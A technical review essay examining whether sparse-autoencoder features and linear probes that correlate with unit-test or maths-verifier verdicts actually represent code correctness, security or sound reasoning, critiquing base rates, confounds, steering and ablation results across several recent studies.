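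This verdict is exact, but it covers only whether the program passes the given tests. A program that just returned the three answers listed in the prompt would pass, and a sound method with one misspelled variable would fail. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) distinguishes between whether code compiles, whether it passes all its tests, and whether it is secure. A program that does not compile cannot pass, so a feature that correlates with failing the tests may only track broken syntax. Code can also pass its tests and be insecure. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) used a benchmark that tests for both. On its Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder wrote working code 88 per cent of the time, but code that was both working and secure only 56 per cent of the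 time.

### What a correlation can mean before any code exists

Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. A feature's activation there can reflect at most how likely the model is to solve the problem, which may depend on the problem's difficulty, topic or length, or on whether the model saw something similar in training.

When the model samples its answers at random, this limits how large the correlation can be. Let $P$ be the model's chance of solving a given problem and $p$ the average of $P$ over all problems. The correlation between the verdict on one sampled program and anything computed from the prompt alone is at most

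$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{p(1-p)}} .$$

If the model solves half the problems 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, the limit on the correlation is 0.6. At a temperature of zero, the model's chance of solving a given problem, $P$, is always 0 or 1 and the limit is 1, but even a perfectly correlated feature would be predicting the result rather than responding to the code.

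Before a model writes code, a linear probe can predict fairly well whether the code will pass its tests. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe at the same position in a different small model, Qwen3-4B, using 444 programming problems. The probe's AUROC on held-out problems was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. However, the problems range from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well their difficulty ratings, or a classifier that reads the problem's text, would predict the result.

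Sternfeld and colleagues come closer to ruling out task difficulty as the explanation. They made tiny changes to prompts, such as replacing one character, and trained a separate probe for each task to predict whether the resulting program would both work and be secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led the model to omit a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. The average AUROC was about 0.70, even though each probe's prompts all described the same task. The activations therefore contain some information about the particular program that will follow. Part of that information may be the typo's location, since a probe probably saw other changes to the same words during training.

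The probes did better on flaws whose repair adds a step, such as validating a file path (0.753), than on flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption setting (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the program's structure before it starts writing and makes local choices as it goes. They seem to have defined the two groups after seeing the scores, so this explanation needs a new test.

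### Two detectors against an always-on feature

Tahimic and Cheng searched the more than 400,000 features in all 26 layers, excluding any that were active on over 2 per cent of ordinary text. The highest t-statistic was 5.7 for failure and 5.1 for success. Chance alone would produce a maximum of about 4.7 among 400,000 independent features, so the results on held-out problems matter more than these scores.

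On those problems, the failure feature had a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.821. The success feature had a recall of 0.828, a precision of 0.362 and an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code.

The model's programs passed the tests for 29.9 per cent of the problems and failed for the other 70.1 per cent. By the base-rate formula given earlier, a feature that is always on would score 0.824 as a failure detector, slightly more than the failure feature did. The same always-on feature would score 0.460 as a success detector, clearly less than the success feature did.

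The published percentages all fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116. The number of times each detector fired follows from that:

| | Failing programs (272) | Passing programs (116) | F1 | F1 if always on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure detector fires | 268 | 113 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Success detector fires | 169 | 96 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The failure detector fires on 381 of the 388 problems. The model failed four of the other seven and passed three. The success detector is more useful. The model passed 36 per cent of the problems on which this detector fired and 16 per cent of the rest, a gap about four times its standard error. Because 84 per cent of the programs it did not flag were wrong, the absence of a flag would even predict failure better than the failure detector does.

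The failure feature may still contain some information that was lost by tuning its threshold for F1, which favours a detector that always fires. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, and with 388 problems an unrelated feature would usually fall within 0.03 of 0.5.

Tahimic and Cheng describe the failure feature as a detector of anomalies such as null values, partly because its decoder direction raises the probability of tokens like "None". But the decoder direction shows which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to write, which can differ from what activates the feature. Here, the feature activates on a programming problem that contains no faulty code.

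### Why the score rises with temperature

Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens. When Tahimic and Cheng raised it from 0 to 1.4, the failure feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They take this as evidence that anomalies remain detectable no matter how random the sampling is.

Temperature only affects the tokens that come after the prompt, so the feature's activation on each problem is the same at every setting and only the verdicts change. The feature therefore cannot have become better at detecting anything. A feature that was active on every problem would reach an F1 of 0.986 if 97.2 per cent of programs failed. That failure rate is plausible for a small base model at a temperature of 1.4, though the paper's text gives no pass rates for temperatures above zero. Failures could also become easier to predict if only the simplest problems still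 passed, but the higher F1 is not evidence of that.

The instruction-tuned model passed 38.4 per cent of the problems, and the failure feature's F1 fell to 0.772. The F1 of a feature that was always on would have fallen from 0.824 to 0.762, so most of the drop comes from the lower failure rate. Tahimic and Cheng infer that instruction tuning reuses mechanisms from earlier training. Instruction tuning cannot have created features that were already in the base model, but Tahimic and Cheng did not compare the model with an untrained network, so they have not shown that training produced the correlation.

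### Steering towards success

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose different features with the highest separation scores. Adding the success feature's direction at a strength of 29 fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the right ones. On 388 problems, that is 11 fixed and 17 broken, so the pass rate would fall from 29.9 to 28.4 per cent. One of the fixed programs was meant to count the characters in a string. It had returned zero for every character, and after steering it counted them in a loop.

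Some of these changes may have little to do with correctness. Tahimic and Cheng compared steering with an unsteered baseline, whose correction rate is zero by definition, so even one repaired program would count as an effect. Their comparison with a layer 1 feature that did not distinguish right from wrong programs is more informative. In a separate experiment, removing that feature's direction fixed 5.5 per cent of the wrong programs, more than steering towards success did. Removing a direction is not equivalent to steering, but the result shows that an arbitrary disturbance can make a failing program pass. The single-character typos in Sternfeld and colleagues' experiments also sometimes repaired code.

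Steering with the failure feature worked even less well. The search for an effective strength selected 287, where the model mostly repeated the digit 8. The feature's direction most strongly promotes variants of "eight", and the feature is in the last layer, where adding a direction affects the next token almost directly. The control feature also ruined the output at this strength.

Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the failure detector predicts an error, to avoid breaking correct programs. At their reported threshold, this would make almost no difference, because the detector fires on 113 of the 116 problems the model gets right. An untested alternative is to steer only when the success detector does not fire. This would leave 96 of those problems unsteered, though it might also miss some programs that steering would repair.

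Directions that do not come from an SAE can give better results. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* derives a direction by contrasting correct and incorrect code in two models of up to 7 billion parameters. Adding it repaired failing programs and raised the pass rate by up to 15.6 per cent, while subtracting it broke working ones. A direction's ability to separate correct from incorrect code did not by itself predict how well it steered. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered attention heads for security and correctness at once, which reduced vulnerabilities by 26.9 per cent on average and raised functional correctness by 7.5 per cent.

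### Removing the success direction

Tahimic and Cheng also removed the success-steering direction from the model permanently. If $d$ is the direction, written as a row vector of length 1, they changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream to

$$W' = W - W d^\top d ,$$

so that no layer could add anything along $d$. The model then failed 83.6 per cent of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 19.0 per cent after the same operation with the control direction. This is the largest effect in the study, and it shows that the model depends on something along this direction.

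Removing the direction may take away the model's ability to write code at all. After the removal, the model often produced only comments, some of them relevant to the task, or nothing. An empty answer fails the unit tests just as a wrong algorithm does, so the test results can't distinguish the loss of a representation of correctness from the loss of the ability to write code. The direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which Python needs for its layout. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code, which is a weaker claim than that it represents correctness.

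Ablating a feature changes the model only where that feature is active, but this edit applies at every token and also removes whatever other features contribute along the same direction. The control was a single direction from a much earlier layer, and that direction may matter less to the model for unrelated reasons. A closer control would remove directions from layer 16 that are equally active at the end of the prompt but unrelated to passing. It would also help to score the remaining programs separately for whether they run and whether their answers are right.

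Removing the failure direction fixed 2.2 per cent of the wrong programs, fewer than the 5.5 per cent fixed in the control. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that they had not found an effective failure feature.

### Why the predicting and steering features differ

The two pairs of features differ because Tahimic and Cheng selected them with different statistics. They used the t-statistic for prediction because they wanted a feature whose strength varies with the chance of success, and the separation score for steering because they wanted one closer to on-or-off. The two success features are distinct, though both are in layer 16.

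This does not show that the model has one mechanism for predicting success and another for producing it. The success-steering feature has a separation score of 0.221, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61 when using only whether the feature is on. It therefore predicts about as well as the features chosen for prediction, although its score was computed on the data used to select it. Neither statistic measures the effect of changing a feature, so there was no strong reason to expect that a feature whose on/off state better separates passing from failing code would also be better for steering. Testing all four features for both prediction and steering would show whether the distinction is real.

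### Reading correctness and vulnerability from finished code

Once a program is written, a correlation between features and test results could reflect the code itself. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) had four models read finished programs and used a direction in each model's activations to pick the correct program from four candidates. With the best settings on one benchmark, this method picked correctly 71 to 77 per cent of the time. When they derived the direction from a different set of problems and kept the same settings, accuracy was 36 to 41 per cent for three of the models.

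This may be because the correct examples were the benchmark's own solutions and the incorrect ones were a language model's failed attempts, so they also differed in style. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore created pairs that differed only in a small bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The new direction separated these pairs well but did not work for choosing among real candidates. A direction can therefore score highly on carefully matched examples and still work only on examples made the same way.

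Results on code security depend heavily on how the question is posed. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied C programs before and after programmers had fixed a vulnerability. Probes distinguished types of vulnerability with a median AUROC of 0.877, but distinguished vulnerable programs from secure ones with an AUROC of only 0.648. Yet when the researchers compared the two versions of each program, a single direction ranked the vulnerable one higher in 87 to 88 per cent of pairs.

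These results are compatible because programs differ from one another far more than a fix changes them. Suppose a fix lowers a program's score by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so that the score falls in about 87 per cent of pairs. If scores vary between programs with a standard deviation of 1.9, a random vulnerable program outscores a random secure one only about 65 per cent of the time. A feature could likewise respond consistently to a fix and still correlate weakly with the verdict across a mix of programs. Melo and colleagues add that their direction may partly track whether code has been edited at all, which they could not rule out without comparable pairs of harmless edits.

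Rui Melo's code repository, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs* (rufimelo99), applies SAEs to the same kind of data in several programming languages. One feature detected the programming language, but seemed to distinguish families of vulnerability because some flaws are more common in some languages. Far more features were associated with secure code (12,588) than with vulnerable code (3,445). Melo attributes this to vulnerable code mostly lacking defensive constructs, such as input checks. If so, a search for features that turn on when code is vulnerable may find little, even though many features turn off.

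High scores for detecting bugs need the same checks as high scores for predicting whether code passes its tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) reports an F1 of up to 0.89 using SAE features from two small models. A detector that flagged every function would score 0.67 if half of them had bugs, and more if most did. *SAGE* (2026) argues that ordinary SAEs tend to discard vulnerability signals because these are faint, rare and contribute little to reconstruction, so it tailors its SAEs to the detection task. But if the labels influence which features an SAE learns, a match between a feature and the labels is weaker evidence of how the model itself organises the information.

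Even a reliable security feature might not affect what the model writes. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the activations at each generated token with a direction for security flaws, and found that models often write insecure code even though they represent the flaw as they write it.

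## Features that separate rewarded from unrewarded reasoning

Unit tests run the program a model has written, but the usual verifier for a maths problem checks only the final answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how such a verifier extracts the answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference. Researchers who look for features of good reasoning usually hope that the reward also reflects whether the steps leading to the answer were sound.

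### Errors in the reward label

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four maths datasets. They treated GPT-4o's judgements as correct, after checking that these agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99 per cent of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but the verifiers accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers on average, and 78 per cent on one of the harder datasets. On a set of general science questions, one verifier accepted just 47 per cent of the right answers. A rule-based verifier may reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours", or 90° because the reference is $0.5\pi$. The verifiers wrongly rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

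*TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of wrongful rejections. The verifier's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes an audit that ran four verifier configurations on the same rewritten answers. All the answers were equivalent to the reference, but the configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of them. Two papers that report a correlation between features and correctness may therefore have used quite different labels for correctness.

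Verifier errors can change what a correlation measures. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 answers right, and the verifier rejects 14 per cent of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the wrongful rejections are random, a feature that tracked correctness perfectly would have a correlation of 0.87 with the verdict. Suppose instead that the verifier rejects every answer in an unusual format, which the model uses for 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones. A feature that only detects this format would have a correlation of −0.35 with passing, because it is on for 140 answers and none of them pass. Yet half the answers in this format are right, the same share as overall.

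In RLVR, the same verifier errors also affect what the model learns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies training with verifiers that make systematic mistakes, including one that rejects correct answers containing a common LaTeX marker. Training with that verifier favors dropping the marker, so a feature for the marker could weaken even if the model's reasoning doesn't change.

A verifier can also accept a right answer reached through flawed reasoning or given with no reasoning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, one rewarded answer to a geometry problem contained only the number 40 in a box. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's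 25 came from flawed reasoning. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these 32 to study this problem.

### What separated high-reward from low-reward answers

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues asked whether rewards could help an SAE learn features of good reasoning. They used a public collection of rollouts from GRPO, a common form of RLVR that compares rollouts of the same problem. Each rollout had a reward between −1 and 3. After discarding text that was very short, repetitive or not in English, they kept 1,000 rollouts with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B on this text and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its layer-22 activations. They used the reward to select the rollouts but did not include it in the SAE's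 loss.

To measure how well the two groups separate, the team used the silhouette score. For each rollout $j$, let $a_j$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b_j$ its average distance to those in the other group. The score is the average over all rollouts of

$$\frac{b_j - a_j}{\max(a_j,\, b_j)} .$$

The separation score is near 1 when rewarded and unrewarded reasoning form two tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that individually scored above 0.1 and mapped them into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar examples close together. The score rose to 0.79. They point out that this increase comes from the selection, since they chose features for separating the groups and then measured the separation on the same data.

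A classifier that saw only the text could also tell the groups apart. It used the frequencies of short word sequences, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out rollouts. In a further set of cross-validated tests, the team removed parts of the text or used only a few structural cues:

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Full text | 0.84 |
| Text without digits | 0.85 |
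| Text without answer and structure cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the model produced a complete, well-formed answer. Of the high-reward rollouts, 99 per cent contained a boxed answer and all closed their reasoning section, compared with 69 and 83 per cent of the low-reward rollouts. A feature that detected only the boxed answer would have an AUROC of 0.65. The paper does not break down the reward, so part of it may be credit for format, in which case the label would partly measure completeness.

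There is strong evidence of a confound, but weaker evidence that it is mostly completeness. The three structural cues beat guessing by 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the full text, and their score is very uncertain (0.70 ± 0.20). Removing the words that signal structure and final answers hardly lowered the text classifier's score, so other differences in wording must also separate the groups. Some of these could come from topic, because the team did not match the two groups by problem.

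The team also tried an SAE trained without the rewards, from the public Llama Scope collection. Its silhouette score was 0.012 on all features and 0.02 on the 50 that differed most between the groups, and no single feature scored above 0.059. They attribute the 0.79 to fitting an SAE to this data, but acknowledge that this control does not isolate the effect of the rewards. Their own SAE was trained on maths solutions and the public one on ordinary text, so an SAE trained on unfiltered maths solutions would be a better comparison. The silhouette score is also a demanding measure. A linear classifier can easily separate some groups that overlap heavily in thousands of dimensions, so the public SAE's features may distinguish rewarded from unrewarded reasoning without forming clusters.

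Each result comes from a single run, and the SAE trained for only 500 steps. The team interpreted two of the separating features, one as representing mathematical symbols and the other, less clearly, as representing words such as "formula" and "must". They did not steer or ablate either feature. They fine-tuned a second model on maths problems but did not apply an SAE to its checkpoints. The study therefore provides no evidence that training on rewards creates such features or that the model uses them.

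### Reasoning features from a word list

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection that appear only after training for reasoning and that improve a model's performance when amplified. The paper studies a version of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with rule-based rewards.

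They did not use an outcome verifier to choose the features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that the model used much more often, of the kind people use when thinking aloud, such as "maybe" and "wait". A program can check whether a token is near one of these words, so the list works as a property verifier. Each feature's ReasonScore is

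$$\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{+}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_k \mu_k^{-}} .$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's mean activation near the words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its mean activation everywhere else. The sums run over all features. $H_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the feature is active around all ten words rather than one or two. The team read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536 and judged that 46 matched a reasoning behaviour.

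They then steered with each of the 46 features, adding its decoder direction at twice its maximum activation. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, 9 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. The team ran further tests on the nine best features and one that shortened the reasoning. The best feature on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, raised accuracy from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent. Another raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent.

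The gain on AIME is four problems. Even if steering had fixed four and broken none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The MATH-500 scores are probably a little high, because the team chose the nine features for their accuracy on the same problems. The team also compared steering only with no steering, which doesn't show how much a random direction of the same size would change the scores.

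The largest gains in accuracy and in reasoning length came from different features, although the paper's summary presents the two together. The feature that most improved accuracy on AIME shortened the reasoning there from an average of 12,400 tokens to 12,000. The feature that lengthened reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5 per cent raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

To learn when the features appear, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text. They then continued training it after replacing the model with the reasoning model, the text with reasoning traces, or both. They counted a feature as present if the resulting SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature's direction.

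| Model and text for the SAE | Top 200 features present | 46 checked features present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Original model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Both switched, text first | 78% | 60% |
| Both switched, model first | 73% | 51% |

The most informative comparison is between 4 and 60 per cent, because the text is the same and only the model differs. It suggests that training for reasoning changed these features, but Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that training may have rotated a feature's direction without creating the feature. The features also came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model with reasoning traces, which favours the last two rows. It would help to know how many ordinary features, such as those for punctuation, pass the same test at each stage. Because this model learned by imitating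 DeepSeek-R1, the new features may reflect DeepSeek-R1's writing style as much as its reasoning.

### A few words that activate the features

Ma, Liang and colleagues examined whether features respond to reasoning or to its typical wording in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. By their criteria, a genuine reasoning feature is active on reasoning, inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and still active when the reasoning is paraphrased. In each of 22 configurations, they selected as candidates up to 100 features that differed most between reasoning traces and general web text.

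In the insertion test described earlier, the team inserted the tokens on which each candidate was most active, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase, and measured the rise in activation in standard deviations. In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 per cent of candidates rose by at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. The team also counted the largest effect across several ways of inserting the tokens. Between 23 and 66 per cent of candidates rose by at least 0.8, which is usually considered a large effect. In two older Gemma models, at most 8 per cent rose by that much.

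The team then examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration. They asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detects and to write counterexamples, both non-reasoning text that strongly activates the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activate it. None of the 248 features in the main configurations met the definition. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

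Zero out of 248 is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the test is. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind. The main experiments did not include a feature already known to track reasoning, so it is unclear whether one would pass. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found that paraphrases also switch off many features in GPT-2 that have nothing to do with reasoning.

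Ma and colleagues also offer a reason an SAE might favour verbal cues. Suppose the activation during reasoning is $x = a\,v + b\,g$, where $v$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and $g$ varies randomly over $m$ other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. Even if the SAE has a feature for every direction, the penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of activations subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each one and sets any smaller than that to zero. Take $a = b = 1$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, and let $g$ have an average squared length of 1. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8. The other activations are typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so the SAE keeps only about 1 per cent of their combined squared size. The SAE can then have a clear feature for the cue and none for the reasoning, even though the model represents both. The negative results therefore apply to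 individual SAE features, and Ma and colleagues say explicitly that the model may spread information about reasoning over many features.

One of the SAEs they tested was Galichin and colleagues' own. On maths traces, inserted tokens raised the activation of 77 per cent of its candidate features by at least 0.2. On general reasoning traces, the figure was 59 per cent. They examined 40 features further, and none met the definition. But they selected candidates by comparison with web text, not by ReasonScore, so the candidates may not include the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had checked.

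Both teams' results could hold for the same feature. Suppose a feature detects "wait" and also makes the model more likely to write it. Steering the model by amplifying this feature could lead it to check its work more often and answer more questions correctly, so better performance under steering is weak evidence that the feature represents reflection. Inserting "wait" into a recipe would also activate the feature without any reasoning, but this does not show that the feature has no effect on the model's answers. Comparing steering with inserting the word into the model's answer would help show whether the feature does more than make the model write "wait".

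Ma and colleagues ran a small experiment steering three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent respectively. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are large. Steering in those directions clearly affects the output, although the loss of accuracy is not enough to show what they represent.

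ReasonScore can also rise during reward training without any improvement in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used it to track features in models as they trained on easy, medium or hard problems. Training on hard problems produced 35 features whose score rose only in that setting, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet hard problems were the least useful for training, and the model trained on them scored 65.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 72.2 per cent for the model trained on all difficulties. Some of the features that grew stronger responded to surface patterns, such as the letters that name points in geometry.

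### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing rewarded and unrewarded answers to the same question removes some of these confounds. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, build this comparison into RLVR. GRPO normally gives every token in a rollout the same credit, positive if the rollout did better than the others for that question and negative if it did worse. SAEPO adjusts the credit for each token. It searches the other rollouts of the same question for tokens with similar feature activations, and computes the token's average similarity to the passing rollouts, $s^{+}$, and to the failing ones, $s^{-}$. The token's score is

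$$S = \rho\,(s^{+} - s^{-}), \qquad \rho = \frac{2\min(n_{+},\, n_{-})}{n_{+} + n_{-}},$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of passing and failing rollouts. The factor $\rho$ is 1 when half of them pass and 0.5 when two out of eight do. The method standardises the scores and adds a multiple of them to the usual credit. When all the rollouts get the same verdict, the method makes no adjustment.

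Like stratifying by problem, this rules out the question's topic, difficulty and wording as explanations, so the algebra and geometry confound described earlier could not arise.

The answers can still differ in length and completeness. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 problems from two small reasoning models. Compared with right answers to the same problem, wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. Some answers may have reached the length limit before a conclusion, which would make them both long and wrong. Cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong even among complete ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B on three datasets.

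A feature that becomes more active as an answer gets longer could predict failure even among answers to a single question. In Nagilla and colleagues' data, it would have predicted success, because high-reward rollouts had a median length of 1,211 words and low-reward rollouts 453. Comparing answers to the same question also does not remove the verifier's errors, since two rollouts may give the right answer in different forms and the verifier may accept only one.

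Zhao and colleagues ran one test that controlled for length and completeness. They used a language model to change a single step in a finished rollout, for example from "8 × 3 = 24" to "8 × 3 = 25", and left the rest of the text unchanged. The score of the edited tokens fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations across 304 edits that introduced an error, and rose by an average of 0.16 across 120 edits that fixed one. Both changes were statistically significant, so the score depends on the content of a step as well as the overall form of the answer. But the model may not need to represent correctness for this to happen. If most passing rollouts contain "8 × 3 = 24", changing 24 to 25 makes the step less similar to them.

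The edits also affected the final answer. When the team cut off each rollout just after the edited step and let the model continue, introducing an error reduced the success rate from 74 to 17 per cent, and fixing one raised it from 15 to 32 per cent. This does not show that any SAE feature affects the outcome, because the team changed the text, not a feature.

Training with SAEPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six maths benchmarks from 35.56 to 38.68 per cent. Reversing the sign of the scores reduced it to 25.48 per cent, so the scores clearly contain information that training can use. The evidence that the SAE itself is needed is weaker. The same method reached 36.53 per cent with the model's raw activations. Eight problems, seven of them from one competition benchmark, account for about nine tenths of the SAE's lead over that result.

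Features for volume and spherical coordinates were among the highest-scoring on geometry problems. A feature for "So" and "But" was among the lowest-scoring on algebra problems. Galichin and colleagues count "but" among the words that signal reasoning, so their method and this one can rank similar features in opposite ways.

### Choosing training problems

Some uses of a feature-verifier correlation do not require the feature to affect the model's output. IRDS, the method of Li and colleagues, uses one to choose problems for RLVR. For each candidate problem, it samples eight rollouts and counts how many pass. It turns this count, $s$, into a difficulty weight $d$ and a trainability weight $r$. If $P$ is the model's unknown chance of solving the problem, these are the expected values of $-\log P$ and $P(1-P)$ given the count. Starting from the assumption that all values of $P$ are equally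 likely, they come to

$$d = \sum_{k=s+1}^{9} \frac{1}{k}, \qquad r = \frac{(s+1)(9-s)}{110} .$$

A problem that the model never solves has a difficulty weight of 2.83 and a trainability weight of 0.08. For a problem that the model solves four times out of eight, the weights are 0.75 and 0.23.

IRDS uses SAE features to represent what each problem is about. It groups related features into 256 clusters, such as one for circle geometry, and records how active each cluster is on each problem. It prioritizes combinations of clusters where difficulty is high relative to trainability. It then selects problems one at a time, choosing the one that contributes most beyond those already selected, so near-duplicates add little.

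With a fifth of the available problems, Qwen3-4B reached an average accuracy of 67.0 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 63.1 per cent for the best alternative selection method and 56.2 per cent for random selection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage over random selection was only half a percentage point.

Clusters used to choose training problems only have to group problems that call for similar skills, whatever the features do inside the model. If a geometry cluster correlates with failure only because geometry problems are hard, the correlation isn't evidence that the cluster causes errors, but it still shows where the model needs practice. The intervention is training on the selected problems, and the trained model's accuracy measures its effect directly.

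The method also depends heavily on the pass counts. Without the trainability weight, accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell to 47.9 per cent, well below random selection, because the method then favoured problems that the model never solved. Replacing the SAE clusters with a compressed version of the model's gradients lowered accuracy on this model by 4.5 points, to 62.5 per cent, and on the other two by between 1.1 and 2.1 points.

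Li and colleagues also found that six superficial properties, including length, explained almost none of the variation in which problems IRDS chose. When they shuffled the verifier's results among the problems, the directions IRDS had prioritised disappeared. The accuracy figures come from one training run per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. IRDS also computes its weights once, before training, so they may become inaccurate as the model learns to solve the problems it used to fail.

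## Steering and removing features chosen by correlation in question answering

A correlation between a feature and correct answers is enough for choosing training problems, but most people who look for such features also hope to use them to change the model's answers. Multiple-choice questions are a convenient way to test this because each answer is a single letter. A researcher can change a feature and immediately see whether the model prefers a different option.

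### Correlate, steer and keep what helps

CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, uses correlation as a first filter and an intervention as the test. It correlates each feature with the verdict on the model's answers and considers only positive correlations. It then sets the steering strength of feature $i$ to its mean activation on the $n_1$ examples the model got right:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} a_{i,j}.$$

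The method adds $c_i d_i$ to the residual stream at every position from the last token of the prompt onwards. The simplest version uses only the feature with the highest correlation in the whole model. A larger version uses the feature with the highest correlation in each layer except the first, which gives 25 features in Gemma-2-2B. The pruned version keeps only those of the 25 that raise accuracy on a validation set when used alone.

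The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly or, for HarmBench, the percentage of harmful requests it refused. Each figure is an average over five runs, or three for GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | Pruned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
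| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The drop on GSM8K has a standard deviation of 24.4 points. Two runs that stayed near 54 per cent and one that fell to about 12 would produce these figures, so the method may be erratic on this task rather than consistently harmful. Cho and colleagues suggest that the steps of a solution need different kinds of steering, while CorrSteer adds the same vector at every token.

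The pruning step roughly measures how often a feature that correlates with success also improves it. On Llama-3.1-8B, 87 of the 155 candidates (56 per cent) survived across five benchmarks, from 5 of 31 on MMLU-Pro to 27 of 31 on HarmBench. A feature that moved accuracy up or down at random would survive up to half the time, so the overall rate is weak support for the filter. The HarmBench rate is also uncertain because its validation set contained only about 12 requests.

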